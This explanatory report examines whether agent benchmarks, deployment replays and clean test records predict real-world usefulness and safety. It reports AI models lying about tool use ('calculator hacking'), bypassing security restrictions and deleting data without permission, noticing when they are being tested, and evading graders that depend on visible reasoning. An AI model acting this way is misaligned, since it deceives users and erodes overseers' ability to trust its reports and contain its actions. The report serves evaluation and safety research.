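The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software projects, and checks the fixes with the projects' own tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code and decide which changes to merge, rejected half of the fixes that passed, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject code that people write, so the difference between an agent and a person is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

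The difference between passing and acceptance can remove most of the benefit an employer expects. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours. Giving it to an agent costs the developer 40 minutes, for writing instructions and reviewing the result, and if the result is unacceptable, the developer does the whole task anyway. With *p* as the chance that the developer accepts the work, the expected time is

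40 + (1 − *p*) × 120 minutes

If the agent passes the automatic tests 80% of the time and the developer accepts everything that passes, the expected time is 64 minutes, which saves 56 minutes. If the developer accepts only half of what passes, *p* falls to 40% and the expected time rises to 112 minutes, which saves 8 minutes. The saving would be larger if the developer could repair rejected work quickly, and smaller if some of the accepted work caused problems later.

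Acceptance rates can also change which agent is more useful. An agent that passes 80% of tasks and has half of its passing work accepted delivers usable work on 40% of tasks. One that passes 70% and has 70% of its passing work accepted delivers usable work on 49%. An employer that looked only at the automatic score would choose the first agent.

People judge models' more open-ended work even less favourably. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a working week on tasks with clear answers and still fail to produce work an expert would use.

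In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities. This directly tests whether an employer would accept the models' work, though it covers only one employer with its own standard. A model that falls short of a good employee could still be worth using for first drafts, especially if it is cheap.

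### Work that passes the available tests and fails later

A reviewer can catch ugly code or a useless research plan more easily than work that looks good on every case tried so far but fails on the next one. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of failure happens on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours.

In one task, the agent designs an electric aircraft. It gets a brief, a working design, a catalogue of parts and a few practice flights, but it can't run the simulator that will grade its design. That simulator flies the submitted design in 34 hidden conditions. In most of the other tasks too, the agent can develop its solution on some cases and is scored on others. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve.

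Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. These scores don't measure what share of ordinary engineering the models can do, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the best agents already did well. Of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed automatic checks, 26 remained.

The drop in score from the cases agents could use to the hidden ones is more useful to an employer. It averaged 17.6 points on the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two. The drop was 3.1 points or less on five tasks where the hidden cases were much like the available ones, but 67 to 70 points on two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions. Without those two tasks, the average drop was 12 points. One software attempt in seven passed every available check but scored zero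 on the hidden cases.

The 14 models still ranked in nearly the same order on the available cases as on the hidden ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which came eighth on the hidden cases but would have come fifth on the available ones. An employer can therefore probably find a good agent by testing several on its own past cases, but that agent is likely to do worse on new cases, especially if the work changes.

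Cole and colleagues asked 14 models to forecast their hidden scores, and all were too optimistic, by an average of 21 points. The models also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the score, but only 55% of the ranges did. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned that its solution might not work on new cases, but the forecasts in those runs were just as far off. In a follow-up on two tasks, the researchers gave agents another hour and told them to check each change against the available cases, but their scores didn't improve. An agent's statement that its work is ready is therefore weak evidence, and an employer needs to test the work on cases the agent hasn't seen.

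Cole and colleagues call the drop a "deployment gap", but nobody used these solutions in a real business, and the hidden cases cover only what the task writers thought of. *OWE-Bench* is a stricter test of whether an agent can finish a task, but it doesn't test whether an engineer would accept the design or whether a company would build more aircraft.

Which model performs best also depends on how much time an employer allows. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when agents had an eighth of the full time or less, but lost by 10 points when they had all of it. The stated time limit also affects scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when the researchers told it it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. A published score may therefore be a poor guide for a company that sets much shorter deadlines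 than the testers did.

Results can also vary between attempts at the same task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had seven models attempt 36 long research and engineering tasks three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models' average scores were 0.237 apart, but the gap was only 0.122 when the researchers counted each model's best attempt. The weaker models could often produce good solutions, but did so less consistently. An employer that can run several attempts and pick the best therefore has less reason to pay for the most consistent model. But in *OWE-Bench*, choosing the best of eight attempts by its score on the available cases gave only about half the improvement of a perfect choice.

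### Success on work that people delegate

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. These tasks are closer to real use than those in any benchmark, because the researchers needed the work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose as follows.

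| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, their 50% time horizon on this work was probably no more than about four hours. METR's new tests put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, which is at least ten times as long. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR estimate human time differently, and OpenAI's researchers may not have used the same model for every task. But a difference this large suggests that employers shouldn't assume an agent can handle jobs as long as its time horizon on a benchmark.

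Naam finds a larger difference at 80% reliability, where he estimates that agents can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, but they are extrapolated from an index of general capabilities rather than measured directly by METR. Naam also notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Even if that explained a full factor of ten, the METR-style estimates would still be three to four times as long as his.

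The success rate also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The overall rate can therefore rise because people delegate different tasks. If researchers first gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of tasks, and later chose monitoring 80% of the time, the overall rate would rise from 52% to about 68% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI acknowledged that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the reported improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

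It isn't clear how much of the successful work was good enough to use without changes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence about whether agents finish real tasks, but weaker evidence about whether people accept the results.

### Does the organisation produce more?

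Even if people accept an agent's work, they may not get more done. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used models from early 2025. The trial shows that a tool can make steady progress on benchmarks while slowing skilled people down. The models are now badly out of date, so it doesn't show that agents slow developers today.

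METR found it harder to repeat such a study in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers kept some work out of the comparison because they expected AI to speed it up. If the tasks where AI helps most are missing, the study will underestimate AI's benefit.

Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measures output well. Suppose a developer finishes one task in 60 minutes alone, or three tasks in 90 minutes with three agents in parallel. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, but the developer completes twice as many per hour. A study that measured only the time each task took would show a slowdown. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at the same time during their busiest periods, according to Infobae.

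Counting activity, by contrast, can make agents look more productive than they are. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers clearly find agents useful, but neither figure measures what they produced. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had found that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

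METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a whole organisation produces more. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on an internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

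Both figures could be roughly right. If agents make people 12 times as fast at half of their work and don't help with the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.85 times as fast. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

The 1.9-fold figure is better evidence, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Anthropic didn't have a comparable group of researchers working without agents, and other things changed during the year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence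 that METR found most informative.

The measure of output is also a benchmark index. It suggests that the test scores of Anthropic's models now rise about twice as fast as before, but it doesn't show whether the models' usefulness to employers has also grown twice as fast.

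## Can replaying real deployments forecast how a new model will behave?

A developer whose model is already in use has a record of what real people ask for, which the designers of a simulated business lack. Before releasing a new model, the developer can have it answer some of the same requests and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and it has compared its forecasts for several models with what happened after release. The forecasts cover conduct, such as how often a model lies or writes banned content, but not how much money an agent would make or whether anyone would accept its work.

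### How deployment simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with recent ChatGPT conversations, using software to remove identifying details. They pick user messages at random and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax allowance, got an answer, and wrote, "Did you check this year's rates?" GPT-5.4 would receive the conversation up to and including that question. If it claimed to have searched the web when it hadn't, its reply would count as lying about tools.

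Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write grading instructions for each kind. Another language model, the grader, reads each conversation and decides whether the last reply is an example. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags, so 20 flagged out of 200,000 gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. The researchers then freeze the instructions and the forecast so that they can't adjust either to fit the outcome.

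After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They can then see whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, how close the forecast was, and whether they missed any kind of misbehaviour.

### How good were the forecasts for GPT-5.4?

Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of behaviour, then measured the actual rates in about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The table shows six of these behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

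| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. The forecast was also well below GPT-5.2's rate, so it predicted a decline in a behaviour that then became three times as common. A developer relying on the forecast, with a limit of 10 cases per 100,000, would have approved a model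 whose actual rate was more than three times that limit.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for several releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

Knowing whether a problem will get better or worse may be enough for a release decision. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the difficult prompts in OpenAI's existing safety tests, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Both methods covered nine kinds of banned content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. In three of the difficult prompts'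 six misses, all on extremism, the models' scores didn't change at all.

But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so the results across all 27 cases matter too. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of them and the difficult prompts did in 16, a much narrower lead. Getting the direction of a small change wrong usually matters less.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviours and releases. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast would have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

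The assumption that nothing will change is therefore a serious rival. Williams and colleagues had planned in advance to compare the two using a score that is lower when a forecast made the actual outcome more likely. For each behaviour it is

−[*a* ln *f* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *f*)]

where *a* is the share of replies that showed the behaviour and *f* is the forecast share. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

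This average depends largely on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were left out, and would have done much worse if lying about tools were left out. The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong there.

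Williams and colleagues filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and a revised set on 20 April, after the release, having made the simulation more realistic. They hadn't yet looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted the revision to them. But anyone deciding about the release would have had only the March forecasts. Those didn't beat the assumption of no change, and their lead over the difficult prompts could easily have been chance. In the researchers' final analysis, the simulation beat the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours and on average. They don't treat that result as confirmed, because they corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

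One test so far has shown that replaying old conversations can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour that the old model never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in a simulation of that release. However, the researchers ran this simulation after they knew about the problem, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the test gives little evidence that the method would find rarer, unexpected problems.

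### Where the errors came from

A replay's forecast can be wrong because the software around the model differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having it answer its own users' messages again. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference between the replayed and real behavior had to come from the software or from chance.

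The total error is the product of the two:

actual ÷ forecast = (actual ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ forecast)

Suppose a behaviour occurs 12 times per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.4. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives a rate of 6, and the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, gave 9. The software halved the rate from 12 to 6, and using the older conversations then raised it by half to 9. Because these errors partly cancel, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

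For GPT-5.4, the software caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the system that generated the replayed answers and the one that serves real users. They have since fixed that difference. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

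Replaying more recent conversations might reduce the rest of the error. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users didn't necessarily cause the weekly variation.

A developer can measure the software error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for dishonest and other misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates rather than its real ones. This cancels distortions that affect both models equally, but not those that affect one model more than the other.

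OpenAI also couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because its simulation changed too much after that model's release. GPT-5.4 therefore remains the main test of forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the results.

### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

Models can behave differently when they know they are in a test, so a replay is more useful if it looks like real use. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

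| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation. It mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file with a particular name. Some real conversations also look like tests, because users try out what the model can do or ask for help with schoolwork.

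These results are the best argument for replaying conversations, but a low average could hide frequent suspicion of being tested in the cases that matter most. Suppose one reply in 1,000 gives the model a chance to do something seriously harmful, and the model suspects a test in half of those cases. That would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which would be hard to notice in the first row of the table.

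### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write text. A coding agent also edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems, and its next step depends on the results. OpenAI can't let an unreleased agent do this on live systems just to find out whether it would delete something important. It also can't restore every outside system to its state at the time of the original conversation.

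Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex. The simulator had the recorded session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can execute other commands on the code in the copy.

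GPT-5.4 judged the simulator's realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That test checks only whether simulated sessions look real, so passing it doesn't show that forecasts based on them are accurate. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model running the simulator, so it may have missed mistakes that another model would have caught. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for that model's own release, simulated sessions passed as real 42% of the time.

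Even with a perfect score from the judge, the forecast could be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often cause misbehaviour. Suppose tools fail in 2% of real sessions and the agent bypasses a security restriction in 5% of those, for a real rate of 0.1%. If simulated tools fail in only 1% of sessions, the forecast will be 0.05%, half the real rate. A judge comparing one pair of sessions at a time would hardly notice the difference, because nearly all sessions have no failure in either version.

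When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real sessions. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it didn't test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast slightly more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. The rate of serious cases, such as deleting data without permission, was 0.01% for both models.

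The GPT-5.6 forecast comes closer to a real test. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more of these serious actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. But OpenAI reports this comparison only in general terms, and some of the sessions it replayed came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card (2026)* warns that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

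### One turn or many months

All of these forecasts cover a single turn, which is everything the model does between receiving a user's message and replying. A coding agent can do a lot in one turn, but when an agent runs a business, its mistakes build up over many turns. Suppose a new shopkeeping agent is slightly more willing to give discounts than the old one. A replay might show it agreeing to a few more requests, but it wouldn't show customers learning that the agent gives in, telling their friends and asking again the next day. Each replay would also start from accounts that the old agent had kept, so the new agent would never have to work from its own bookkeeping.

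Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and aimed to estimate how often a model misbehaves in a reply, rather than how a business will be doing after a year.

Andon Labs instead starts from a running business, using a method it calls an environment fork. It copies a real agent's history and surroundings at a chosen moment, and software simulates everything that happens afterwards. The real business carries on, and Andon Labs can rerun the simulation from that moment as many times as it likes.

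Replaying can help estimate how likely a failure is when it has happened only once. After Gemini's radio station played the song associated with Nazi marches, Andon Labs recreated the request and gave it to four models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Gemini sometimes played the song even after its reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need to be careful.

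Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The two perfect records are less conclusive, because a model that plays the song one time in ten would still refuse 25 times in a row about 7% of the time. Forecasting offensive broadcasts would also require knowing how often listeners make such requests, which the test doesn't measure. If the other models took over the history that Gemini had built up, they may have behaved differently than they would on stations they had run from the start.

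A fork also makes the simulation harder to recognise at first. On stage, Petersson asked a new copy of an agent from the San Francisco store whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store. But once simulated people answer the agent, a fork has the same weaknesses as any other simulation, and the longer it runs, the smaller the share of its history that is real. Forks therefore seem better suited to testing one decision many times than to forecasting a year's profit. Petersson's talk doesn't compare any fork's result with what the real business did next, so it provides no evidence about how accurate such forecasts would be.

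### Forecasting from a company's own records

A company with no past agent runs to replay may still have years of records of how its staff and software do the work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) used a multinational company's purchasing records to forecast how accurately an agent could take over the process. The records cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as creating an order, receiving goods and paying an invoice.

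Pal and Bhattacharya's method looks up what usually happened next in each kind of situation. If staff recorded an invoice in 70 of 100 similar cases, an agent that always records the invoice should match them 70% of the time. They calculated these shares from the earliest 80% of cases, then tested the agent on the rest. The agent handed a decision to a person if there were fewer than 50 past examples, if the value was high, or if the next step was too hard to predict. At one setting, they predicted from the earlier cases that the agent would be right on 67.5% of the steps it took alone, and it was right on 63.7%. Across all the settings, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 3.4 percentage points.

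The forecast was close, but the agent was simulated by a simple rule that always chose the most common next step, without a language model. A step counted as right only if it matched what the company had done. The study therefore mainly shows that the company's purchasing changed little between the earlier and later cases. A real agent could do worse, for example by inventing an invoice number. It could also take a sensible step that staff hadn't taken, which this method would count as an error. Pal and Bhattacharya accept that their audit can't replace testing a deployed agent.

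The results for whole cases may be more useful to a company than the accuracy of single steps, which alone would lead it to expect far too much. In 42.3% of the test cases, the agent never had to ask a person for a decision, but only 16.1% of all cases were completed without a person or a mismatch. Most of the cases the agent handled alone therefore had at least one mismatch.

### Old users, imperfect graders and private data

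A replay can only include situations that people have already brought to a model. If a developer lets its next agent make payments for the first time, old conversations will contain no payments to test it on. Users may also give a more capable model harder or riskier work. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts stayed fairly accurate between successive GPT-5 models, but they caution against expecting the same after a sudden change in what a model can do.

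Even very large records can have few examples of a particular situation. When Pal and Bhattacharya described purchasing situations in detail, about one step in eight fell into a situation with fewer than 1,000 past examples. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through OpenAI's API, which companies use to build their own products. Its results may not apply to a customer-service agent that a retailer built on the same model.

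A forecast can match the measured rate even when both are wrong, because the same grader produces both. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the rate measured after release could both be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. Graders also depend on models' written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception, and future models' reasoning may reveal less.

OpenAI tested the grader for its coding agents against human labels and reports that the grader detected 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, but 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. When the researchers removed a category of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions, it still detected most of the serious cases in that category but rated fewer than half of them as serious. The grader could therefore underrate the severity of a new kind of misbehaviour.

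Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from the public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. External testers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

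WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may be less useful for forecasting how other developers' models will behave. It also contains only chats, and Williams and colleagues didn't test whether public data could forecast the behaviour of agents that use tools. A company choosing an agent would probably get better forecasts from its own records, as long as the new agent will do the same work for the same kinds of customers.

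## How much testing do rare, costly failures require?

Replaying old conversations can forecast misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the replays. But the failures a company fears most, such as an agent sending a large payment to a fraudster, may happen only once in many years of work, so a tester will usually see none. A record without failures puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but that limit is low only if the record is very long.

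### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails seriously in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, which means that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that the agent completes *n* runs without a serious failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that fails in 50% of runs has only a 3% chance of five clean runs, so five clean runs are good evidence that an agent's failure rate is lower than 50%. An agent that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of five clean runs, so they are weak evidence against a failure rate of 20%.

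By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. To find the highest rate that remains, the 95% upper limit, they set the expression above equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
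|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Five runs are too few to show how often a model fails seriously. Even if all five of a model's runs on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard went smoothly, its true rate of serious failure could be as high as 45%. A rate that high isn't necessarily likely, and the true rate could be zero.

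A single failure raises the number of runs needed to keep the upper limit at 1% from 300 to about 470.

Requiring a test record with no failures can also lead a firm to reject a good agent. The firm with the invoice-paying agent broke even at a yearly failure rate of 10%, so it would need 29 simulated years without a failure. An agent with a true yearly failure rate of 2% would be worth $16,000 a year to that firm, but it would have a 44% chance of failing at least once in 29 simulated years.

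Andon Labs puts one run of Vending-Bench 2 at 60 to 100 million tokens, so 300 runs would take 18 to 30 billion. The fees for those 300 runs would be $243,000 with GPT-6 Astra ($810 a run), about 12 times what the invoice agent saves in a year, and about $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol ($104 a run).

A developer with many customers needs to show a much lower failure rate. If 10,000 firms adopt an agent and the developer wants to expect no more than one serious failure a year among them, each firm's yearly chance of one has to be 0.01% or less. Showing that takes about 30,000 clean runs, or roughly $24 million in fees with GPT-6 Astra. A large developer could pay this, but the result would apply only to one model in one scaffold and one simulated business.

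### How risk builds up over time

A daily failure probability of 0.1% sounds small. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup> ≈ 31%

Counting days instead of years makes the sample look larger but adds no evidence. A tester needs about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, to show that the daily failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The yearly risk could still be as high as 31%. Showing that the yearly risk is no higher than 1% takes about 109,000 such days, which is again about 300 years.

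This calculation also assumes that days are independent and equally risky, which they often aren't. If an agent writes the wrong account number in its notes on day 40, it may repeat the mistake every day after that. Early days can be safer than later ones. A tester could collect 3,000 days without a failure from 100 runs of 30 days each, but 30-day runs would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's bankruptcies in CEO-Bench, which came around day 190.

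Whole runs can also be too similar to each other. CEO-Bench uses a single random seed, so 300 runs would mostly be repeated tests of the same market.

Changing the model or scaffold weakens the evidence further. A long clean record for Claude Opus 4.7 would have been a poor guide to Claude Opus 4.8, which lost far more money to scams. Developers now release new models every few months, so few models will stay in use long enough to work in one real shop for eight years.

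### Do agents give the same result twice?

Whether testers should spend a fixed budget on repeating the same tasks or on trying new ones depends on how consistent the agent is. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so a single attempt at each task reveals all its failures. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so one success at a task is weak evidence that it will succeed the next time.

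Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each task five times. The tasks were 26 customer-service requests from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding facts online. The researchers scored each task as

(2*s* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

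where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers also combined consistency with how well the models handled changes in wording or faulty tools, and how well they estimated their own chances of success. Over 24 months of releases, this combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate.

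The researchers reported safety violations separately from the combined score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. The newest models broke rules less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. But each test used only one scaffold, and a language model judged the violations.

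Repeating a task many times can reveal failures that a single attempt would almost always miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and complied at least once with 74% when asked each one 10,000 times. A company that tests its agent once with each fake invoice could similarly miss one that fools the agent one time in a thousand, and a fraudster could keep sending it until it worked.

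### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Testing takes even longer if the risk changes over time, because the tester has to measure it separately at each stage.

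Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean record is likely to continue. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no knowledge of it. If the system has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

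*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

By this formula, an agent that has run a shop for one year without a failure has a 50% chance of getting through the next year without one. It would need nine years without a failure for that chance to reach 90%.

Knowledge from other sources can improve these odds, but a good history with similar products helps less than one might expect. If *n* earlier products all met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will also meet it as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe versions of an agent, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, and this figure holds only if the new version is similar to the old ones.

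Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs a new period of testing without failures after each fix.

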